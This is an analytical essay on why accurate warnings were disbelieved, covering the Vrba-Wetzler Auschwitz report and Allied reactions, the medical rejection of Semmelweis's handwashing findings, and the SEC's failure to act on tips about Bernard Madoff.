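In April 1944 two Slovak Jewish prisoners, Rudolf Vrba and Alfred Wetzler, escaped from Auschwitz. Both had worked there as clerks and memorized the dates, sizes and origins of the transports. *The “Myth” and Reality of Rescue from the Holocaust* (Baron, 2000) describes how Jewish leaders in Slovakia questioned them. The men gave their accounts separately before the two were combined, so an error or invention by one man was more likely to be noticed. The report described the camp's layout, its gas chambers and its daily routine. The woman who translated it into Hungarian said it was so dry that the men might have been explaining how to bake bread.

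Vrba particularly wanted to warn the Jews of Hungary, whom the Germans had not yet begun to deport. The report reached Budapest by early May. Between 15 May and early July, the German and Hungarian authorities deported about 437,000 people, most of them to Auschwitz.

Secrecy and disbelief kept the warning from spreading. Rudolf Kastner, a Zionist leader, kept it secret while he negotiated with the SS for Jewish lives. Samu Stern, who led the Jewish council in Budapest, suggested that two rash young men might have imagined it all. In PBS's *Against Mind and Heart*, Jonathan Freedland describes György Klein, a young man who worked for the council and believed the report as soon as he read it. Klein warned his uncle, who was furious with him for repeating nonsense. Klein found that young people tended to believe him, but middle-aged people with families, careers and property did not. This is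 one man's experience, but it suggests that people resisted the report more when they had more to lose by believing it.

When a bishop confronted Hungary's ruler, Miklós Horthy, about the deportations in late May, Horthy gave a more comfortable explanation. He said that Germany had asked for workers and wanted whole families so as not to separate them. By the end of June, the report had reached Switzerland, where newspapers printed 383 articles about Auschwitz, and Horthy had received appeals or warnings from the Pope, the King of Sweden and the United States. He halted the deportations in early July, and most of the Jews of Budapest survived. Baron gives the report much of the credit, but also considers foreign pressure and Germany's worsening military position decisive.

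Baron argues that the report had most effect when people read all of it. Allen Dulles, the head of American intelligence in Switzerland, had apparently seen only a short summary when a British journalist showed him the full text. The journalist said that Dulles was shocked and immediately prepared a cable to Washington. The War Refugee Board, which Roosevelt had created in January 1944 to rescue victims of the Nazis, received summaries in June but not the full text until 1 November. Its director, John Pehle, had only passed on an earlier proposal to bomb the railway lines, but once the full text arrived he pressed the War Department to bomb Auschwitz. These are only two cases, and other evidence had accumulated by November, but they suggest that cutting the detail from a strange report can make it less convincing.

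### Explanations for the disbelief

The American journalist Varian Fry, who had helped refugees escape from occupied France, tried to explain the disbelief in an article published four days after the Allied declaration. *The Massacre of the Jews* (Fry, 1942) put much of the blame on the First World War, when newspapers reported that German soldiers speared babies on bayonets and cut off children's hands. Investigators later found that most of these stories were inventions, and people learned to dismiss any atrocity story as propaganda.

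Some officials made this connection themselves. Karski told Lanzmann that Lord Selborne, who was responsible for Britain's work with European resistance movements, said he knew Karski's story was untrue but thought it useful, like the atrocity stories of the previous war (EHRI's *Jan Karski*, an archive's summary of the interview).

A history of false reports is a good reason to doubt new reports of the same kind, but a much weaker reason to doubt other kinds of evidence, such as intercepted German messages, which were not written to influence the British public. Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, had access to these messages, but according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Great Britain & the Holocaust*, he said in August 1943 that Poles and Jews were exaggerating German atrocities to stiffen British resolve.

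Karski put more weight on the lack of precedent. He thought people could not grasp the extermination because nothing in their education or experience resembled it. Silberklang agrees that the idea of killing every member of a people, including those who posed no threat, was literally unbelievable at the time.

Fry's article complicates this explanation. His readers knew about many earlier massacres, including the recent killing of the Armenians, but they attributed them to less enlightened ages or to "half-barbarous peoples" and assumed that these precedents did not apply to modern Germans. Fry had made the same mistake. In 1935, the day after he watched Nazi stormtroopers beat Jews in the streets of Berlin, a Nazi press official told him that radicals in the party intended to exterminate the Jews. Fry only half believed him until the pogroms of November 1938.

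The crime also seemed pointless. Roger Allen, a Foreign Office official, wrote in August 1943 that he could not understand what advantage a gas chamber had over a machine gun or starvation. Horthy's story about workers fitted the expectation that the Nazis would have a practical purpose, because a country at war has an obvious use for labour. Fry argued that people were applying their own standards to the Nazis. They should have asked whether the killing made sense to the Nazis, since Hitler had publicly threatened the "annihilation of the Jewish race in Europe" in January 1939.

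Antisemitism made some people discount the witnesses. Allen distrusted the reports partly because they "tended to come from Jewish sources". In August 1944 another British official, commenting on the Vrba-Wetzler report, allowed for "usual Jewish exaggeration", and the US Army magazine *Yank* rejected material from it as "too Semitic". The victims were among the few people in a position to know, so anyone who discounted Jewish testimony was ignoring much of the best evidence, even though it is fair to ask whether witnesses have an interest in being believed. Prejudice cannot be the whole explanation, because Jewish leaders in Jerusalem and Budapest also had doubts.

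The Allies' war priorities explain their inaction better than they explain the disbelief. Karski recalled that by the time leaders had good reason to believe the reports, they had already decided to defeat Germany as quickly as possible and would not divert resources. These priorities may still have encouraged disbelief, because an official who accepted the reports would have faced demands he did not want to meet. Culbertson's worry about Wise is consistent with this but does not prove it.

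Of these explanations, the memory of false atrocity stories and the lack of a close precedent best justify the doubts of summer 1942, including those about the Riegner telegram. They do not justify the State Department's failure to start checking the telegram at once. By 1943 neither was a good reason to reject the central claim.

### What the American public believed

In January 1943, a few weeks after the declaration, Gallup asked Americans whether it was true or just a rumour that Germans had killed two million Jews since the war began. Just under half thought it was true, more than a quarter called it a rumour, and the rest had no opinion.

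By late 1944 most Americans accepted that mass murder was taking place. Gallup asked whether stories that the Germans had murdered many people in concentration camps were true, and reported on 3 December that about three-quarters of Americans thought they were (Gallup, 1944).

Gallup also asked people to guess the number of dead. Greene and Newport report in *American Public Opinion and the Holocaust* that 36% put it at 100,000 or fewer, and just under a quarter at more than a million. By then, the Germans and their collaborators had killed more than five million Jews. Most guesses were far too low, although the comparison is not exact because the question covered only concentration camps and the Germans had shot over a million of their victims elsewhere.

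If a poll had asked only whether Americans believed the reports, most would have said yes, even though many of them imagined a crime less than a fiftieth of its true size. Someone who underestimated the crime that much might support punishing the killers after the war but see no need for an emergency rescue.

Gallup's polls also cast doubt on Arthur Koestler's claim, made in January 1944, that nine out of ten Americans dismissed the atrocities as propaganda. Koestler, a writer who had prepared a version of Karski's account for the BBC, cited an opinion survey, but Gallup found far less disbelief both a year earlier and a year later.

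### Did disbelief or unwillingness matter more?

Historians disagree about how much the disbelief mattered. Walter Laqueur's *The Terrible Secret* (1980) emphasized that many people had heard about the killings but few had accepted what they heard as true. David Wyman's *The Abandonment of the Jews* (1984) put more blame on the US government, which had confirmed the reports by November 1942 but created no rescue agency for another fourteen months. Richard Breitman's *Official Secrets* (1998) used the German police messages to argue that the British government knew a great deal by 1941 and kept much of it secret.

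William Rubinstein argued in *The Myth of Rescue* (1997) that no action available to the Allies could have saved any Jew who died, given what they knew, what anyone proposed at the time and what was realistically possible. If he is right, disbelief had little effect on the death toll. Baron objects that Rubinstein pays too little attention to when information arrived and who received it. Baron also writes that historians generally agree that bombing the railway lines to Auschwitz would have been effective, but this overstates the agreement, since Rubinstein disagrees. The halt to deportations from Hungary is a serious problem for Rubinstein's sweeping claim, because it followed publicity and diplomatic pressure that the Allies could presumably have applied some weeks earlier.

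Comparing what governments did before and after they confirmed the reports can help separate disbelief from unwillingness. Very little changed in the year after December 1942. Karski presented a series of requests on behalf of the Jews to the State and War Departments in 1943, and recalled that the answer to each was "impossible". In June 1944, the War Department rejected proposals to bomb the railway lines, stating that this would divert aircraft from decisive operations. Baron adds that John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, was not convinced that the atrocity stories were true, so disbelief and unwillingness may both have been present in the same office.

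Officials could have offered some forms of help without deciding how much of the story was true. In 1942, Fry proposed that the United States admit the few refugees who escaped and intern them while it checked for spies. Even an official who thought the reports were probably exaggerated could reasonably have agreed to this. Public opinion was an obstacle to admitting refugees before the war, when 72% of Americans opposed letting in more Jewish exiles from Germany. But by April 1944, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Did Gallup Omit Its Own Holocaust Poll?*, 70% supported giving temporary refuge to people whom the Nazis had persecuted. Roosevelt admitted one group of 982 refugees, as Mosaic's *Have Gallup and the Holocaust Museum Cherrypicked Data to Defend FDR?* (2018) notes.

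Disbelief therefore seems to have mattered most in 1942, when it delayed confirmation and publicity, and in 1944 among the Jews of Hungary, who had only weeks to hide or flee. For the Allied governments after December 1942, unwillingness to act was probably a larger obstacle than disbelief. Silberklang leaves open whether Allied leaders ever fully grasped what they had announced, and officials who did not intend to act had little reason to try to understand it.

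## Why did doctors reject Semmelweis's findings?

In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant at the Vienna General Hospital, concluded that doctors were killing women in childbirth by carrying matter from corpses on their hands, and that washing in a chlorine solution would prevent most of the deaths. Many doctors adopted the washing, contrary to the popular story that they felt insulted and refused. But they rejected his explanation, and some of their objections were reasonable.

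The hospital's own records documented the deaths, so Semmelweis, unlike Karski, was not asking anyone to take his word for what had happened. The dispute was about what caused the deaths.

### The two clinics

Childbed fever is a bacterial infection that women can catch during or soon after birth. The hospital had two maternity clinics. From late 1840, the first clinic trained male medical students and the second clinic trained midwives. The clinics took turns admitting patients, usually for a day at a time, so which clinic a woman went to depended largely on when she arrived.

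Semmelweis published the figures in his 1861 book, *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever*. From 1841 to 1846, the first clinic recorded 1,989 deaths in 20,042 births, or 9.9%. The second recorded 691 deaths in 17,791 births, or 3.9%. The true gap may have been wider, because the first clinic sometimes moved sick patients to other wards, which recorded their deaths. But some of the gap may have come from differences between the patients. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, suggest that healthier women found it easier to avoid the first clinic, which had a terrible reputation.

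The philosopher Carl Hempel (1966) made a famous example of how Semmelweis worked through the possible explanations. Semmelweis rejected some because they conflicted with known facts. Many doctors blamed a harmful influence in the atmosphere, but this should have affected both clinics. Overcrowding could not explain the gap between them, because the second clinic was more crowded.

Semmelweis tested other explanations. A priest on his way to dying patients walked through the first clinic ringing a bell, and some people thought the fright made women ill. The priest agreed to take another route, but the deaths continued. Semmelweis also had women give birth on their sides, as they did in the second clinic, but this did not help either.

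In March 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student accidentally pricked his finger with a knife during an autopsy. Kolletschka's body showed the same kinds of inflammation as those of the mothers. Semmelweis inferred that Kolletschka and the mothers had died of the same disease, from the same cause. He concluded that the knife had carried "cadaverous particles" into Kolletschka's blood, and that doctors and students, who went from autopsies to the maternity ward, had carried them into the mothers on their hands. The student midwives did not perform autopsies. Soap left a smell of corpses on the hands, so from the middle of May Semmelweis made everyone in the first clinic wash their hands in chlorine.

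### Deaths before and after the washing

The table shows deaths in the first clinic. The figures up to May 1847 follow the recalculation by Stang and colleagues, and the later ones come from Semmelweis's tables, with his arithmetic corrected.

| Period | Death rate | Deaths | Births |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | 11.3% | 2,117 | 18,793 |
| November 1846 to March 1847 | 4.9% | 75 | 1,523 |
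| April 1847 | 18.3% | 57 | 312 |
| May 1847 (washing began mid-month) | 12.2% | 36 | 294 |
| June 1847 | 2.2% | 6 | 268 |
| July 1847 | 1.2% | 3 | 250 |
| August 1847 | 1.9% | 5 | 264 |
| September 1847 | 4.6% | 12 | 262 |
| October 1847 | 4.0% | 11 | 278 |
| November 1847 | 4.5% | 11 | 246 |
| December 1847 | 2.9% | 8 | 273 |
| All of 1848 | 1.3% | 45 | 3,556 |

A rise in deaths in autumn 1847 led Semmelweis to broaden his theory. In October the examiners washed only with soap after touching a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb, and eleven of the twelve women then giving birth died. He concluded that decaying matter from living patients was also dangerous, and made staff wash in chlorine between examinations.

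The death rate more than halved in the winter of 1846–47, before anyone used chlorine, which was awkward for Semmelweis. He explained that another assistant, Breit, had been in charge during those months, and that Breit and his students rarely performed autopsies. The rate jumped in April, the first full month after Semmelweis returned to the post and to his regular dissections. He accepted the implication and wrote that only God knew how many patients had died because of him. This pattern supports his theory, but someone who did not know about the autopsies would have seen a death rate that fell, rose and fell again.

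The second clinic's staff did not wash in chlorine, but its death rate also dropped, to 1.3% in 1848, so some of the first clinic's improvement probably had another cause. However, from 1841 to 1846 the first clinic's death rate had been about two and a half times the second's. At that ratio, about 120 women would have died in the first clinic in 1848, and only 45 did. The washing probably saved many lives, though fewer than the first clinic's drop from 11.3% to 1.3% suggests.

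### Doctors who washed but disagreed

According to Allchin's *The Tragic Hero of Childbed Fever*, doctors in England and much of Germany adopted handwashing. It cost only some chlorinated lime, so it was a sensible precaution even for a sceptic. If the first clinic's death rate had matched the second's in 1846, about 350 fewer women would have died there. A doctor who saw only a 1% chance that washing would achieve this could still expect it to save three or four lives a year.

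Carl Braun, who replaced Semmelweis as assistant in 1849, attacked his theory for years. Braun listed 30 possible causes of childbed fever and put infection from corpses 28th. But he also wrote that he enforced handwashing strictly, and that no student who had touched a corpse should examine a patient on the same day. Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant*, calculated that from April 1849 to the end of 1853 the first clinic had 66 more deaths than it would have had at Semmelweis's average rate. A return to the 1846 rates would have meant about 2,200 more.

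Their finding contradicts *Semmelweis and the aetiology of puerperal sepsis 160 years on*, which claims that the washing stopped after Semmelweis left Vienna in 1850 and that deaths rose as a result. The death rate did reach 9.1% in 1854, a year Jadraque and Carter's figures do not cover. The washing may have lapsed by then, but the 1854 figure is weak evidence that it had, because the second clinic also had a very bad year.

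### The objections

*Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) argues that the main objection to his evidence was that a fall in deaths after handwashing began did not prove that handwashing had caused it. Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg who had watched the handwashing in Vienna, published the first clinic's annual figures in April 1849. An editorial in a Paris medical journal replied with this objection and pointed to the "capricious and singular fluctuations of epidemics". The paper translates both documents. Johann Klein, the professor in charge of the first clinic, made the same objection.

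The objection was fair when applied to the first clinic's figures alone, because the hospital's death rate had dropped from 8.1% in 1826 to 2.2% in 1827, long before the handwashing began. Comparing the two clinics would have answered the objection much better than repeating how far the rate had fallen in one of them.

Semmelweis also had no accepted explanation of how the particles caused the disease. Levy, a professor in Copenhagen, objected that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could not kill a patient (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025, *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*). Germ theory later explained that it could because bacteria multiply inside the body. Without that explanation, many doctors gave Semmelweis's theory a low prior probability and found it easier to believe in another fluctuation in the death rate.

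A mechanism also helps people judge where a result applies. Vienna's dissecting rooms were unusually busy, and a doctor elsewhere could not easily tell whether the figures from there applied to a hospital where students rarely saw a corpse.

The surgeon Joseph Lister persuaded other surgeons much more easily than Semmelweis had persuaded doctors, though his statistics were weaker. In 1870 he reported on 75 surgical patients, compared with patients from earlier years, and Lynøe and colleagues say that surgeons soon accepted his antiseptic method. Lister had a possible mechanism, because Louis Pasteur had by then proposed that microorganisms cause infection. His method also treated the air around the wound, which suited doctors who believed that bad air spread disease, and it did not blame the surgeon's hands. It is hard to tell which of these advantages mattered most. A mechanism is not always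 necessary, since Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine had won acceptance without one.

The English doctor John Snow met similar resistance when he argued that contaminated water spread cholera. In 1854 he persuaded a local council in London to remove the handle of a suspect pump, but the epidemic was already declining. The Board of Health, which blamed bad air, saw "no reason to adopt this belief", according to *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*.

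Semmelweis made his position harder to defend by claiming that decaying matter caused every case of childbed fever, when his evidence showed only that washing prevented many cases. Doctors at the time usually defined diseases by their symptoms and expected each to have several causes. Semmelweis defined childbed fever as the fever that decaying matter produces, and one critic complained that this was only a verbal trick. If a woman fell ill when nobody could have infected her, he said that the matter had formed inside her own body. This can happen, but the explanation made it very hard for any case to count against his theory. A sympathetic reviewer quoted by Allchin wrote that Semmelweis "owes us a proof" that there was only one cause.

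Semmelweis's claim that the disease had a single cause also set him apart from doctors who already thought it was contagious. Alexander Gordon in Aberdeen and Oliver Wendell Holmes in Boston had suspected years earlier that doctors and midwives spread it. *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the rise of germ theory* quotes Semmelweis explaining how he differed from English doctors, who treated decaying matter as one cause among several. His advice was not very new to them, but in much of continental Europe the idea of contagion was itself controversial.

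### A poor presentation

Semmelweis did not publish a full account until 1861, fourteen years after the handwashing began. He and his students wrote to leading obstetricians, and he lectured in Vienna in 1850, but most doctors heard about his work secondhand.

Some of these accounts were misleading. In December 1847 his friend Ferdinand von Hebra wrote in a Viennese journal that the washing had cut the death rate from 18% to 2.45%. Kadar and Croft show that the 18% figure covered only April and May 1847 and left out the three months before, when the rate was below 4%. A reader who knew the clinic's recent record had good reason to distrust the comparison.

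Others narrowed the theory to matter from corpses. Charles Routh, a former student, presented it this way to a London medical society in 1848, as did Josef Skoda, a professor who supported Semmelweis, in a lecture in Vienna in 1849. Schreiner argues in *Ignaz Semmelweis: a victim of harassment?* (2020) that leaving out living sources of infection gave critics an excuse to dismiss the whole idea. This is plausible, because childbed fever also occurred where nobody dissected corpses. But Wieger's article described a midwife who had infected many women with one dirty sponge, and the Paris journal still rejected the evidence.

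Lynøe and colleagues, in *Medicine, Health Care and Philosophy*, mainly blame the accepted way of thinking. They call the resistance "eminence-based", meaning it rested on the authority of senior doctors. Klingvall's *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands*, a summary from Uppsala University, says doctors rejected the findings because they did not fit accepted ideas, "not because of weak evidence".

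The study itself, however, also blames Semmelweis's supporters for publishing early results, from before his theory included living patients as a source of the disease. It says that the better figures for 1848 did not appear until 1861. But Wieger had published the 1848 death rate in 1849 without persuading the Paris journal, so it is doubtful that waiting a year would have helped much.

Lynøe and colleagues suggest that Semmelweis should have presented the washing as a "black box", offering no theory and reporting only what doctors did and how many patients died. This seems like good advice because it would have separated the well-supported claim from the disputed one, though it would not have answered the objection about fluctuations. Parusniková (2023), whose article prompted the study by Lynøe and colleagues, warns that attributing the rejection to the dominant way of thinking may make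 dogmatism seem normal in science.

### Politics and personality

Younger professors at the medical school, including Skoda, were competing for influence with older ones such as Klein. Jadraque and Carter argue that the younger professors used Semmelweis's success as a weapon against Klein, perhaps without agreeing with Semmelweis's theory. Klein had also introduced the dissection of corpses into obstetricians' training, so he had a personal reason to resist the conclusion that this practice killed patients. He did not renew Semmelweis's appointment when it ended in March 1849.

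This conflict prevented a check that might have been decisive. Skoda persuaded the faculty to appoint a commission to compare the monthly deaths over many years with the times when particular assistants and students had worked in the dissecting room. If deaths had repeatedly risen and fallen with dissections, chance would have been a very poor explanation. The records existed, and comparing them would have taken little effort. Klein, who was not on the commission, protested, and the ministry stopped it. Blocking the comparison is much harder to excuse than doubting the theory.

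The surgeon and historian Sherwin Nuland blamed Semmelweis's failure on his "passionate arrogance". Semmelweis did write appalling letters, but they date from after his book appeared in 1861, so they cannot explain the reaction in the 1840s. In them he called one professor a murderer who deserved to be remembered as "a medical Nero", and accused another of taking part in a massacre. A friend from his years in Vienna remembered him as "a jolly companion".

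Nicholas Kadar, in *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis* (2019), calls it a myth that Semmelweis's character caused the rejection. He attributes the rejection to the conflict between Semmelweis's theory and every existing one, and to the fight within the university. Richard Horton, reviewing Nuland's biography in The New York Review of Books in 2004, thought Nuland unfair to a man with little scientific training and a serious mental illness. On timing alone, Kadar has the better case for Vienna, because Semmelweis's insults came later, though they are unlikely to have helped him after that.

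### The "Semmelweis reflex"

People now use the term "Semmelweis reflex" for the automatic rejection of new knowledge because it contradicts established beliefs, roughly the definition in ExP Platform's *The Semmelweis Reflex*. People often trace the term to *The Game of Life*, a book by the American writers Timothy Leary and Robert Anton Wilson. As If Productions' *Robert Anton Wilson* dates the book to 1979.

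As early as 1909, Sinclair's *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine* blamed "emotional bias" for the resistance to Semmelweis's findings. Lerner's *Searching for Semmelweis* (2014) describes how a popular 1949 novel and Hungarian national pride helped turn him into a tragic hero.

The case only weakly supports the label. Klein's opposition may have been partly a reflex, and Levy was too sure that a small amount of matter could not kill. But a reflex does not involve weighing evidence, and many critics gave reasons a careful reader could share. The philosopher Dana Tulodziecki (2013), in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, goes further and argues that Semmelweis was not the excellent reasoner philosophers have assumed, which makes the rejection less puzzling.

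Semmelweis and his colleagues experimented on rabbits to answer the demand for proof of causation. In 1849, seven of nine rabbits exposed to infected matter after giving birth developed damage like that found in the mothers, but the experiment ended early. A second series, run by the physiologist Ernst Brücke in 1850, gave unclear results, and Wieger could not infect his rabbits at all. Brücke advised Semmelweis to settle the question by continuing the washing trial on the wards, but by then Semmelweis no longer had a post there.

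## Why did financial regulators dismiss accurate fraud tips?

Over 16 years, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, received detailed warnings about Bernard Madoff, a New York broker. It never finished checking whether he had bought the shares listed on his clients' statements. This would have been much easier than proving what caused childbed fever in the 1840s, because a central depository kept a record of who held which shares.

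Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money taken from later ones. He confessed in December 2008, when clients were asking for more cash than he had. The SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, then investigated how the agency had missed the fraud. His staff searched about 3.7 million e-mails and questioned 122 people. He reported the results to the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009).

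### Six complaints

Kotz counted six substantive complaints, some of which the SEC received more than once.

| Date | What the SEC learned |
|---|---|
| 1992 | An unregistered firm was offering "100%" safe investments with very steady returns. It placed all the money with Madoff. |
| 2000, 2001 and 2005 | Harry Markopolos, a specialist in options, argued that Madoff's results were impossible. |
| May 2003 | A respected hedge fund manager doubted that Madoff was trading options in the volume he claimed. |
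| April 2004 | Examiners found internal e-mails in which employees of another investment firm worked out, step by step, that Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trading. |
| October 2005 | An anonymous investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million suspected a "highly sophisticated scheme on a massive scale". |
| December 2006 and March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" wrote that Madoff had mixed a rich client's money with his firm's, and later that he kept two sets of records. |

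Two magazine articles in 2001 also questioned how Madoff's returns could be so steady. Several of these sources relied on the same published results, so they were not fully independent. The 2004 e-mails were especially good evidence because the employees were discussing their own firm's investment with Madoff, not trying to persuade a regulator.

The SEC responded to the complaints with three examinations and two investigations. None of them competently tested whether Madoff was trading at all.

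### What Markopolos worked out

Markopolos worked for Rampart, an investment firm that managed options. In late 1999 his colleagues asked him to copy Madoff's strategy so that Rampart could compete for the same clients. Markopolos told Congress in *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009) that he suspected fraud within five minutes of studying a one-page summary of Madoff's results.

Madoff said he bought shares in 30 to 35 large companies, chosen to move with the S&P 100, an index of 100 large US companies. He said he also bought put options on the index, which pay out if it falls below a set level, and sold call options, which oblige the seller to pay if it rises above a higher level. The puts insure against large losses, and the fees from selling the calls help pay for them. In return, the investor gives up any large gains.

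The strategy is real, but it limits losses without eliminating them. Suppose a portfolio is worth $100, the puts take effect at $98 and the calls at $102. Leaving fees aside, the investor loses about $2 if the market falls by 10% and gains about $2 if it rises by 10%. An investor who uses the strategy every month should lose money in many of the months when the market falls.

From January 1993 to March 2000, the S&P 500, a broader index, fell in 28 of 87 months. Madoff reported a loss in only three, and the worst was 0.55%. Markopolos also measured the correlation between Madoff's returns and the S&P 500, where 100% would mean they moved in lockstep and 0% would mean no connection. He expected about 50% and found 6%.

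Markopolos then checked whether enough options existed for Madoff's strategy. To protect billions of dollars of shares, Madoff would have needed options covering a similar amount. The Wall Street Journal printed the number of S&P 100 options outstanding on the Chicago exchange, and there were too few. This check took Markopolos less than half an hour, and the whole analysis took less than four hours.

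The option count is the strongest of these arguments because even a brilliant manager could not buy more options than existed. Skill might explain selling shares before every fall, and one of the 2001 articles credited Madoff with an "astonishing ability to time the market". Madoff might still have bought options privately instead of on the exchange. The employees whose e-mails the SEC found in 2004 had considered this and found it inconceivable that anyone would take the other side of so many trades.

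Some of Markopolos's other arguments were weaker. He thought at least one of Madoff's stocks should have collapsed over seven years, but a manager who often moved into cash could have avoided the loss.

The arithmetic showed that Madoff was not using the options strategy he claimed to use, but Markopolos had to infer what he was doing instead. He thought Madoff was either running a Ponzi scheme or front-running, which means using knowledge of customers' orders to trade just ahead of them. Madoff also ran a large, genuine brokerage, so he could have bought shares moments before his customers' orders pushed up the price. The profits would then have been real but illegal, and the options strategy would have been a cover story. Markopolos calculated that front-running could have earned returns of 30% to 60%, so in 2000 he could not tell which explanation was right.

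Madoff's efforts to raise more money later helped Markopolos conclude that the fund was a Ponzi scheme rather than a front-running operation. A Ponzi scheme always needs more money, whereas more money would lower a front-runner's returns and make him easier to catch. In 2002 Markopolos met 14 French and Swiss private banks and investment funds, and each boasted that Madoff would still accept its money even though he had closed his fund to new investors. In June 2005 Markopolos learned that Madoff was also trying to borrow from a European bank.

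Harry Markopolos's 2005 submission, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, listed about 30 warning signs about Bernard Madoff's fund. He called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely" and front-running a slight possibility, which was a fair summary of the evidence. He later told Congress that he had "proved mathematically" in 2000 that Madoff was a fraud. This is defensible because both schemes would have involved lying to investors about the strategy, which is fraud, but he had not proved that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme.

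### How the SEC turned the complaints aside

In 1992 the SEC suspected that the unregistered firm was running a Ponzi scheme. It made sure the firm's customers got their money back but did not investigate Madoff. Staff seem not to have considered that he could have repaid those customers with other clients' money, as the operator of a Ponzi scheme would.

In 2004 and 2005 two SEC offices examined Madoff, one in Washington after the hedge fund manager's complaint and one in New York after the discovery of the e-mails. Neither office knew about the other's work until Madoff mentioned it. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), prepared by outside consultants, found that both teams lacked the expertise to recognize fraud. Before the Washington team had finished, supervisors moved it to an urgent review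 of mutual funds, and it never went back to Madoff.

Both teams looked mainly for front-running, a sensible place to start because it was an obvious temptation for someone with a large brokerage. When they found none, they should have thought a Ponzi scheme more likely, since they had weakened the main alternative. But in November 2005, John Nee, an SEC official in New York, wrote in an e-mail that although there was "still a little mystery as to what Madoff does", neither a Ponzi scheme nor front-running seemed likely (Lamore, Nee and Markopolos, 2005).

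Nee was replying to Peter Lamore, one of the New York examiners, who had just read Markopolos's latest submission. Lamore wrote that Markopolos wanted to make money by exposing the alleged fraud, was "on a fishing expedition", and did not understand Madoff's operations as well as the examiners did. He admitted that earlier e-mails about a Ponzi scheme about to collapse had "spooked" him. He said he felt "much better" now that he had decided Markopolos was wrong.

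Lamore had a reason to ask about money, because Markopolos's covering e-mail mentioned a reward. But Markopolos also explained in the e-mail that the SEC could pay rewards only in insider-trading cases, which he thought might include front-running. In the submission, quoted in Skinner (2008), he noted that no reward was due for reporting a Ponzi scheme. Someone who mainly wanted the reward would have argued for front-running, but Markopolos argued that a Ponzi scheme was more likely. His motives were also irrelevant to the option count, which anyone could repeat using a newspaper.

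The examiners' superior knowledge of Madoff's operations was also a weak reason to dismiss the tips, because much of it came from Madoff. He told the New York team that he had no advisory clients, then that he had four, then "closer to 15". He also said he had stopped using options in January 2004, although the team had information that options were part of his strategy. The examiners noticed many of these contradictions, but they either didn't pursue them or asked Madoff to explain them and accepted his answers.

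Madoff's standing made the tips easier to dismiss. He had been chairman of the Nasdaq stock market and had served on SEC advisory committees. The Washington Times (2009) reported Kotz's view that junior staff were "too trusting" and that many people "just didn't believe Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme". Few leading brokers with a profitable business run Ponzi schemes, so it was reasonable to think a fraud unlikely at first, but less reasonable to keep relying on Madoff's word after catching him in contradictions. Both teams had also discovered that his little-known fund business made far more money than his famous brokerage, and neither treated this as a cause for concern.

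Markopolos's 2005 submission did lead the SEC's enforcement staff to investigate, but they spent most of the investigation on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. Markopolos says that the official in charge, Meaghan Cheung, never asked him a question. This is only his account, but Kotz also found that staff had turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence.

Mike Garrity, an official in the SEC's Boston office, instead spent several hours with Markopolos, who kept explaining at the whiteboard until Garrity understood the strategy and why it could not work. Garrity then found some irregularities himself and passed the case to New York, because Madoff's firm was outside his region. This suggests that the analysis was hard to follow on paper but that a patient official without a background in options could learn it in an afternoon.

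Kotz looked for corruption and found none. One SEC official who worked on an examination later married Madoff's niece, but Kotz found no evidence that the relationship had affected the examination or that senior officials had interfered. He also found that many private investors had seen the same warning signs and decided against investing with Madoff. Their decision was easier because they could turn Madoff down on suspicion alone. The SEC needed evidence before it could accuse anyone, but it needed only a suspicion to ask for records.

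### The check that nobody completed

The Depository Trust Company (DTC), part of the main US clearing house, records how many shares each broker holds. The SEC could have asked it whether Madoff held the shares on his clients' statements. Other organizations had records of his trades. SEC staff came close to an independent check at least five times:

- In 1992 examiners wanted DTC's records, but they got them from Madoff instead of from DTC.
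- In December 2003 the Washington team drafted a letter asking for Madoff's trading data from the NASD, the brokerage industry's own regulator. They did not send it, and later said that the data would have taken too long to review.
- In May 2005 the New York office wrote to Barclays, a bank that Madoff said handled his London trades. Barclays replied that his account there showed no recent transactions, but that a British affiliate also dealt with one of his companies. Nobody contacted the affiliate.
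- The enforcement staff asked the NASD whether Madoff held any options on a particular date. The NASD said he held none, and the staff took it no further.
- The enforcement staff also drafted a letter about Madoff's supposed European trading partners, and decided not to send it.

The inspector general's consultants finally made the check in 2009. According to Madoff's paperwork, one client fund held 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies on 26 January 2005. That was almost 400 times the 90,200 shares in those companies that DTC's records showed for his whole firm. The consultants also compared another client's statements with the trades Madoff had reported to Nasdaq. For one day in March 2005, the statements showed 12 times as many Oracle shares traded as the firm had reported in total.

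Kotz told the Senate that following up any of the enforcement staff's enquiries would have exposed the scheme. The consultants wrote more cautiously that a comparison with outside records would probably have exposed it after further inquiry. Madoff could have said that he traded in Europe or had moved the money into Treasury bills, which are harder to trace. But the European market for US shares was far too small for the trades he claimed, and a 400-fold gap would have been very hard to explain.

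In a jail interview in June 2009, Madoff said he had given SEC staff his Depository Trust Company (DTC) account number in 2006 and had assumed they would call DTC and catch him.

The decision to save time is hard to defend. Markopolos reported that a single fund had over $5 billion with Madoff. If exposing the fraud would have saved even a tenth of that, a $5,000 check was worth making at any probability of fraud above 1 in 100,000. The SEC was also one of the few bodies that could make the check, because Madoff's clients, their auditors and Markopolos had no right to see the trading records.

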